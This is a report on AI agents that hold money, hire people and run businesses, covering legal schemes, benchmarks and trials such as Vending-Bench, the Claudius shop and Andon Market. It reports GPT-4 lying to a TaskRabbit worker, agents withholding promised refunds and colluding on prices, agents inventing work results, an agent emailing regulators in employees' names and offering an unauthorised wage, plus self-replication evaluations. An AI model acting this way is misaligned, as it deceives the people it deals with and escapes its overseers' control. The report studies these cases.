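Some companies claim that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous, since it can then earn and spend enough to "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues reply that this confuses three things. An AI agent has intelligence autonomy if it can act on what it perceives and learns, and execution autonomy if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither. It provides automation, which means that the AI agent can pay without waiting for a human to approve each transaction. Whoever runs the servers can still switch it off, and ordinary banks can offer the same automation through their own software. (Juels co-edited the survey, so this is not a reply from an outside opponent.)

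The reply is persuasive for an AI agent that runs on its operator's computers or on computers it rents from a known company. It doesn't address the pyramid scheme, because the smart contract stays in place after the AI agent is switched off. It also assumes that somebody with access to the servers knows there is a problem and wants to stop it.

An AI agent whose servers have no single owner is a harder case. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between two projects, ElizaOS and Oasis, that lets developers run AI agents on a decentralised network of sealed computers. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that might be built to persist or might escape and copy themselves. They cite research in which AI models completed many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves onto outside servers but not the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle that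 money alone would not have removed, because a hosting company may want to know who its customer is as well as whether the customer can pay.

An AI agent with no clear operator would also pose a problem for regulators. In 2013 the US Treasury's financial-crime office said that people who exchange or administer virtual currency for others count as money transmitters, but people who only use it do not. Allen and colleagues note that an AI agent with its own keys, paying other accounts directly, counts as a user under this distinction. Later cases have depended on who operates a service, and it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue if no human directs the AI agent's payments.

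### Companies under software control

The law professor Shawn Bayern suggested a lawful way for software to control property in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American form of business whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules by agreement.

In Bayern's scheme, someone founds an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder transfers money and computers to the company and then resigns. The company keeps these assets but no longer has a human owner. The program decides what the company does, though only the company is a legal person.

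Many states' LLC laws are an obstacle because they dissolve a company that has no members. The uniform act on which a number of them are based does so after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement. A variant uses two LLCs that own each other, so each has a member that isn't human. An ordinary Delaware corporation would not work, because Delaware requires every director to be a natural person.

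Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, extended the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He claimed that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. Companies can move easily between jurisdictions, and states that compete for their registration fees have little reason to turn them away. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. This problem worsened in one respect in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their human owners. LoPucki expected companies controlled by software to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. He also feared that a company's name would let software hide what it was while it did business and grew rich.

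Such a company could hire people in its own name, and unpaid workers could sue it for whatever assets it had.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the law. One weakness of that reading is that the uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, including a sole member, so the agreement may not bind anyone once there are no members left. A judge may also be reluctant to help a company escape a rule written for this situation. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

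The US tax authority requires a company to name an individual as its responsible party and to report any change within 60 days. If the founder leaves, the record becomes outdated, and someone will eventually ask about it. The software could pay a person to fill the post, but that person could then go to the bank and claim to speak for the company. Karnofsky's AI systems would run the same risk with their human allies. LoPucki's point about punishment is also weaker if such a company needs human helpers, because courts can imprison those helpers, as they did the hosts of the laptop farms.

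Wyoming has come closer than most states to Bayern's idea. Its 2021 law on decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups run partly through smart contracts, allowed an LLC to be managed by a smart contract. People had to be able to update the contract, and the company still had members.

Other states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law bars granting personhood to AI, animals or the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognising AI as a person in 2024. No state appears to have granted AI personhood. These laws prevent an AI system from owning a bank account in its own right in those states, but they hardly affect Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person.

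Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would prevent AI systems from owning property or financial accounts and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Under such a law, a human manager could still sign whatever the software recommends, though he would be free to refuse.

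## What benchmark tests show about AI systems earning and managing money

An AI agent with a wallet or a company card may still waste the money, or never earn any. Researchers test how well AI models earn and manage money by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the same rules for every model. The most relevant benchmarks involve running a small business, doing freelance work, hiring someone for an errand and opening accounts.

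### Running a simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI models run a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. Each run began with $500, and the machine had a daily fee of $2. The agent used a search engine to find wholesalers, ordered stock by email and set the prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

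Software simulated everyone the tested AI dealt with. An AI model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought. A second AI agent filled the machine and collected the cash, as a person or robot would in a real business. This agent was unpaid, so the benchmark tests buying and pricing but not employing anyone.

The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting its cash, the cash still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task beforehand played for five hours.

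| Player | Runs | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Human | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5 | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet beat the human on average but increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Much of that wealth was unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In its richest run, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it already had some in storage. An agent with so much of its wealth in stock would score well on net worth but have little money for wages.

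Most failures started with a small mistake about a delivery. The wholesaler's confirmation gave an expected date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods arrived later in the day. Instead of waiting or checking again, the models often went off on a tangent, and they rarely recovered. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, sent a supplier daily legal threats over goods that had already arrived, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its commands in words instead of issuing them.

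Lack of memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. The models could see only a window of their most recent history, though they could also keep notes. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that window filled up. When Backlund and Petersson varied the window's size for GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, the agents with more memory did worse.

GPT-4o mini also ran the business with different amounts of starting money. With only $100, it sold far less because the daily fee soon used up the money it needed for stock. With $2,500, five times the usual amount, it sold only slightly more, and the runs varied too much to be sure of that difference. This was only one weak model, but the result suggests that an agent that can't keep a simple business going won't gain much from extra capital.

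### A harder version, and ways of cheating at it

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, released in late 2025 by Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs. The benchmark simulates a full year and counts only the money in the account at the end, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds.

Models have improved quickly on this version. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By late July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make about $206 a day for 302 days, for a final balance of roughly $63,000. Opus 5 reached about 18 percent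 of that. Epoch AI treats the $63,000 as what a skilled human could earn, but the figure is an estimate, and the published comparison doesn't include a human who earned that much.

Opus 4.6 kept some of its money by promising refunds and not paying them, in one case to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. In the original benchmark, sales depended on price, variety, season, day of the week and weather, but not on how the agent had treated earlier customers. If the successor works the same way, withholding a refund raises the balance without reducing later sales. Real customers who don't get a promised refund can post a bad review, dispute the card payment or stop buying.

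Better behaviour may lower a model's score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour of recent Claude models, though it still took part in some price-fixing. It also earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but the model may also have been worse at running the business for other reasons.

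In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. The models tried to coordinate their prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 made about $4,000 less than its average when running a machine alone, as one would expect when rivals sell to the same customers. But this was a single contest, with somewhat different rules.

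Researchers have since built tests of larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks for a supermarket, single online shops and a group of up to four online shops that share a warehouse. It also warns that it is hard to tell from an agent's final balance why it succeeded or failed. An agent that earned $8,000 by bargaining well gets the same score as one that earned it by withholding refunds.

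### Doing freelance projects

Selling work is a more direct way to earn money than running a shop, and needs no stock. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects, such as product designs, floor plans, animated videos and data analyses. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety or the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, most of which were past jobs they bought from freelancers on the website Upwork.

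Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The average price was $632.60, but half the projects cost $200 or less. The typical project took a human 11.5 hours.

Three judges compare each result with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time. They took 11 minutes on average, so they could have missed faults that a client would find in a week of use.

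At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. These were mainly cheaper jobs, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. Judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work and missing parts in 36 percent, as in a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

By mid-2026 the best score was about six times higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to July and gives the top score as 16.1 percent. The two top scores differ by less than one project.

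Some of the increase may come from a better test setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until the agent's verdicts matched the humans' on work by earlier AI models, then had the agent judge work by two newer ones. The agent accepted 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, compared with 8.3 percent for the humans, and 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the client wanted was crude. A judge could see the problem only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking at it from several sides.

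This result matters for an AI that pays for work as well as for one that does it. Software may be able to check work cheaply, but if the check passes twice as much work as it should, an AI payer would pay for a lot of bad designs. The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a payer choose between contractors even if it couldn't be trusted to approve each job.

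The benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team, physical labour or a long wait for results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to rise along with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. For example, a freelancer often spends the first day finding out what the client wants, but the benchmark's tasks already include that information.

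### From a score to net income

The Remote Labor Index adds up what humans charged for the projects an agent completes. Nobody pays the agent, and the total does not subtract the agent's costs. For example, if an agent took on 100 projects at $100 each, every attempt cost $10 in computing, and clients accepted 15 percent of the results, it would earn $1,500, spend $1,000 and keep $500.

In general, with an acceptance rate p, a price P and a cost per attempt c, the agent makes money if

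p·P > c

The break-even rate is c/P, which here is 10 percent.

Now add some other costs of freelancing, again with invented numbers. The website takes 10 percent of each payment, winning each project costs $4 in advertising and unsuccessful bids, and each rejected result costs $20 in arguments and refunds. The agent breaks even when

90p = 10 + 4 + 20(1 − p)

which gives p = 34/110, or about 31 percent. At 15 percent it would lose $1,750 on the 100 projects. It has done exactly the same work as before, and its benchmark score hasn't changed.

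Account bans could be worse than refunds. If a website closes an account after the third rejected job, an agent that succeeds 15 percent of the time will complete an average of about half a project before it needs another account, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time will complete about 27. A low success rate that just covers computing costs may therefore be useless to anyone who needs a steady income.

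If the agent checked its own work and submitted only what passed, many bad results might still get through. In tests of the automated judge on Opus 4.8, human judges would have rejected at least 56 percent of the work the automated judge passed.

The actual computing costs are less clear. The Center for AI Safety limited spending to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The table shows what each accepted project would have cost if every attempt had used its whole budget.

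| Model | Accepted | Budget per project | Most that an accepted project could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | About $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | About $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | About $950 |

The average project sold for $633. If Fable 5 had used its full budget every time, it would have needed a success rate of about 24 percent to break even. If it had used half, it would have made a profit at its actual success rate of 15.8 percent. Both calculations assume the projects it completed were as valuable as the rest, which was not true of Manus.

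A real agent would have some advantages the benchmark leaves out. It could bid only for work it does well, such as the sound editing and simple web graphics that agents could already do in 2025. It could also send a client a draft and correct it, as human freelancers do. Choosing short jobs wouldn't help, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on jobs that take humans longer.

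### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The tests so far are about getting money. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, ran the best-known test of an AI model paying a human. Vice reported at the time that GPT-4 had tricked a real person into doing what it wanted, though OpenAI had published only an outline of the test. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the full record.

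The testers did much of the work. They told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher described the pages to it and typed and clicked as it instructed.

GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker from the list and answered his questions. The worker opened the account within about 16 minutes of his first message. GPT-4 sensibly checked the work by trying to log in, but met another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced that plan with one pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

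GPT-4 asked the worker to solve the puzzle, and he did so from a screenshot. When a second puzzle appeared, he asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle too. GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10 percent tip, but by then the puzzle had expired. The researcher stopped the test, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

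GPT-4 lied to the worker after he had already finished the job he was hired for. The lie may have got one more CAPTCHA solved, but that was of no use. The test is decent evidence that a 2023 model could describe a small task and deal politely with the person doing it, but poor evidence that the model could have arranged everything itself, because the testers supplied the money, the accounts, and the ideas of hiring someone and going back to him. It was also only one run with one worker.

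ARC Evals used stricter rules in its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. Humans stepped in only when a model refused a task, not when it got stuck. The 12 tasks ranged from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, according to *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, by an outside programmer who built his own agent. Without help, the agents of 2023 could complete only the easiest tasks.

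### Opening accounts and buying services

A more recent benchmark, RepliBench, covers some of what the testers had to supply for GPT-4. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built it to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include passing know-your-customer checks, which financial firms use to establish who a customer is, and buying computing power from a cloud company.

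On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. These figures combine several kinds of task, so they don't show how often a model passed an identity check. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto new computers and staying there. An AI agent whose only goal is to pay people needs to be able to obtain those resources, but could do without the ability to copy itself and stay on new computers.

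The tasks are simplified, and the institute warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world. It has also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being instructed to.

In a real attempt, an agent would also have to complete several steps in a row. If it has to open an account, pass an identity check, add funds and pay a supplier, and has an independent 60 percent chance of success at each step, it will complete all four about 13 percent of the time. It could try again, but a bank that has rejected one false identity may check the next application more closely. The published results end in the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover any model released in 2026.

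## What happened when AI systems ran real businesses and hired people

In the vending benchmarks, software simulates both the customers and the staff. An AI running a real business has to deal with customers who lie about discounts and employees who oversleep. Since 2025, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Andon Labs (which makes Vending-Bench) and a journalist have given AI agents real stock, money or staff to manage. In these trials, the AI directed anything from no human labour to a shop's full-time staff.

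### Bargaining over second-hand goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. AI agents with $100 each then haggled for them without asking for their approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

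Anthropic ran three other versions of the market alongside the real one, for study only. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the price. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger one did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

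An AI running on a strong model might therefore pay a freelancer slightly less if the freelancer bargained through a weaker one, and the freelancer might not notice. The random assignment makes the price gap fairly convincing, but the goods were cheap household items and the traders were colleagues. Someone negotiating a month's wages has more reason than those traders did to find out what others pay.

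### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. When it needed shelves filled, it messaged Andon Labs, whose employees came and filled them. Andon Labs also acted as its wholesaler, though Claudius didn't know this. So Claudius directed a little human labour, but it didn't have to find the workers.

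The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius offered metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

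Claudius also had trouble with the people who restocked the shop. On 31 March, it invented a conversation about restocking with a woman called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Quarrelling with its only workers over an imaginary conversation may drive them away, which would harm the business more than losing a few dollars on a bad price.

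Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what each item had cost, and could collect payment before ordering. It still had to go through a human to pay for anything. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

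Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and had the same weaknesses. They sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

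Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable despite Cash. It gave more credit to a simple procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. But Anthropic had changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much each one contributed.

Claudius tried to employ someone only once. An Anthropic employee said people were taking goods without paying, and Claudius offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. That was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anybody. Claudius backed down after a colleague pointed out both problems. Its other plans in the second phase included a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law prohibits.

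Anthropic's staff were unusually difficult customers because they had been trying to trick Claudius for months, but outsiders also succeeded. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI that gives in to customers so easily may also give in to a contractor who asks for more money.

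### AI managers with a human intern

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up called HurumoAI in 2025 and made AI agents its executives. He told the story in his podcast *Shell Game*. The agents could use email, Slack and the telephone, and they supervised a human intern.

The agents also invented results. The chief technology officer, an AI agent, phoned Ratliff to report that user testing was complete and that the company's app was running 40 percent better on phones, but none of this had happened. The agents generally did nothing until a message or an appointment prompted them, and then they sometimes didn't stop. A casual remark about a company outing set off a discussion among them that used up their prepaid credit.

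An invented report is worse than the noisy measurements in the standard model of pay, because it is unrelated to what the worker did. An intern whose manager makes up results could work hard and get no credit, or do nothing and get a good review. Ratliff was looking for a good story and had only one intern, so HurumoAI is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

### The café in Stockholm

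Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and gave the lease and starting money to Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Mona managed everything from hiring to supplies, while people made the coffee. According to Fortune (2026), the café's lead agent posted the job advertisements, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the offers. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* names Kajetan Grzelczak as one of the baristas Mona hired.

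Mona could find workers and assign them tasks, but its decisions reflected little knowledge of the café where they worked. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

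PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. This could do more harm than the eggs, since an official might hold the employees to statements they never made. Agreeing to work in a café for a wage doesn't include agreeing to let the café use your name. The North Korean schemes paid people for the use of their identities, but Mona used the employees' names without permission or payment.

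The "boom" in that headline was modest. The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in two weeks. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* gives its opening hours as 11 to 5 every day, so it took about $55 an hour. That had to cover rent, ingredients and the wages of at least one barista. A little later, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put total sales at just over $5,700 and the remaining budget at less than $5,000. Many new cafés lose money in their first weeks, but Mona could keep employing people only as long as Andon Labs' money lasted.

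### Hiring for Andon Market

The largest trial is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave $100,000, a corporate card and internet access to Luna, an AI agent built on Claude, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop opened in April 2026. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and arranged waste collection and a burglar alarm.

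Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment website Indeed. Luna held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. RetailWire says Luna offered jobs to about half of the candidates, and its first hires were two full-time workers. If the figures are right, several people declined or lost interest, but it's unclear whether any objected to an AI manager.

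Luna didn't mention in the advertisement that it was an AI. It explained that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. When an applicant said they couldn't see Luna's face, it replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. In the TaskRabbit test three years earlier, GPT-4 had lied when asked a similar question.

Even so, candidates who didn't ask may have gone through the interview without knowing they were dealing with an AI. The recruitment therefore shows that an AI agent can find workers through an ordinary job site, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people would knowingly apply to one. Fortune also reports that a human company, Andon Labs, was the legal employer and guaranteed the workers' pay.

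Luna also set the pay. *Success* claims that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. No other coverage appears to confirm this, and with so few workers, the difference could reflect their experience or duties. If the women were paid less because of their sex, they would have a claim against Andon Labs, not Luna.

Hiring contractors went less smoothly. Luna picked a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu. The muralist finished the mural, but Luna couldn't reproduce its own logo, so the moon face on the wall looked different from those on the merchandise.

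### Managing people through cameras and messages

Luna managed the staff through email, messages, phone and security cameras. It lost the staff rota at the opening (accounts differ on whether this affected the first or second day) and emailed all the employees to ask whether anyone could come in. It also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them up for sale.

Customers had to pick up a telephone to buy from Luna. Two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, came in June when Luna was offline. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised any form of payment. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging by email to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. Human shop managers usually make sure that staff can take payment while they are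 away, but Luna had not done this for the person it hired.

The staff supplied much of the judgement. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers, but it also kept asking him to pick up a built-in electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster. Unlike Coase's workman, who goes where he is ordered, the clerk sometimes ignored Luna when it told him to check something in the back room, so as not to leave the shop floor unattended.

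Opinions of Luna as a boss varied. The same clerk called it a "decent manager" and liked how readily it gave people time off. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". There were too few workers for a survey to mean much, and they all knew that journalists might ask them about working for Luna.

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post replying to sceptics, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to consult "the Board" when a tool fails or the strategy is unclear. An AI model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but this division of work is plausible. Andon Labs also ran software that compared Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerted staff when Luna broke a rule.

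### The dismissal

One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook had dropped out of Luna's memory, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) explains, and Luna kept forgiving the employee.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, then agreed to dismissal after further prompting. A staff member told it during the exchange that the employee had already received warnings. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company says this is, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss has fired a human,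 but concedes that "we had to remind her to act".

LobsterBlog, a commentary that draws on a report in TIME, goes further and argues that Luna complied only after the human manager made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. If so, Luna had little influence on the decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the company would have stepped in if the dismissal had been illegal or unethical, but it saw no need because the policy was clear. He thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

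Reports also disagree about what happened before and after the dismissal. The Next Web says Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training, but etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) counts 27 late arrivals at the shop without a warning. World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了*, which relays the San Francisco Standard, adds that the dismissed worker had left the shop unattended, taken the company card home and thrown away good stock. It calls this worker the last human employee, which is hard to reconcile with SFGate's account of a clerk who was still there in September.

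Luna had cameras and a record of every shift, so it could have caught nearly every late arrival. But it didn't have the memory to connect one with the next, and it wasn't firm enough to act on them. In July, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". As Raith's model implies, even perfect monitoring won't make workers punctual if lateness never puts their jobs at risk. Luna did act on smaller things. Success reports that it revised the handbook after a camera showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour.

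Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models. The Star reports that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated. This suggests the verdict wasn't unique to Luna. But the pattern of lateness and the missing handbook had already come to light by the time Luna decided, and Luna had failed to notice them itself. It is also unclear which model Luna used. The Star says Claude Opus 4.8, The Next Web says Sonnet 4.6, and News Anyway says it ran on Fable 5 in July, so Andon Labs may have changed models.

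Future AI managers may be less lenient. Petersson told reporters that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Etailment adds that more ruthless models had made more money in other tests. The staff of Andon Market benefited from Luna's eagerness to please, which extended to them as well as to customers. The drawback was that Andon Labs had to intervene several times when Luna failed to follow employment law and the workers hadn't insisted on it.

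### Where the money went

Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. By mid-September, after about five months, just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. Etailment puts both sales and the cost of running the AI at about $20,000. Sales therefore averaged about $4,000 a month, little more than half the rent.

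The shop probably did worse than its reported balance suggests. It started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had about $60,000 left, which would mean it spent about $60,000. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, the AI cost $20,000, and Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock by late April, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). Those add up to $72,500, not counting wages. Either Andon Labs paid some of the bills separately or one of the figures is wrong.

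At $20 an hour, a wage chosen for illustration, two full-time workers would have cost about $35,000 over the same period. That would bring total costs to $107,500 and the loss after sales to nearly $90,000, partly offset by the value of some unsold candles. For this money, the shop employed people for roughly 1,700 hours in total, less than one person-year.

The AI costs about $4,000 a month. A human manager in San Francisco would probably cost more, but not several times more, and could also unpack boxes and take payments when the telephone was down.

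Luna's taste accounts for some of the poor sales. RetailOwner quotes a New York Times description of empty front windows, four copies of a book about mushrooms and "so many candles". Luna also charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, links the store's losses to the firing. The entry's summary is machine-written, and the link is doubtful because rent and slow sales are enough to explain the losses.

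### Which steps the AI carried out

The table follows the six steps of conversion through the three trials with the fullest records.

| Step | Office shop | Stockholm café | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain funds | Humans supplied them; sales later earned a profit in most weeks | Humans supplied them; early sales fell short | Humans supplied them; sales didn't cover the rent |
| Find workers | Humans supplied them | AI | AI, but it chose a painter in the wrong country |
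| Agree terms | AI failed: offered an illegal wage without authority | AI made the offers | AI made the offers; a human company was the employer |
| Check work | Mostly humans | Unclear; staff caught the AI's mistakes | AI recorded lateness but missed the pattern |
| Enforce | AI threatened to change suppliers over an invented conversation | No reported case | AI failed until prompted; humans carried out the dismissal |
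| Repeat | AI, with a lot of human help | AI, as long as the human budget lasted | AI, as long as the human budget lasted |

HurumoAI's managers failed at checking, since they reported work nobody had done. Across the trials, finding workers went best, perhaps because it is mostly writing advertisements, reading applications and talking. The steps that went badly required the AI to remember events from weeks earlier or to refuse somebody.

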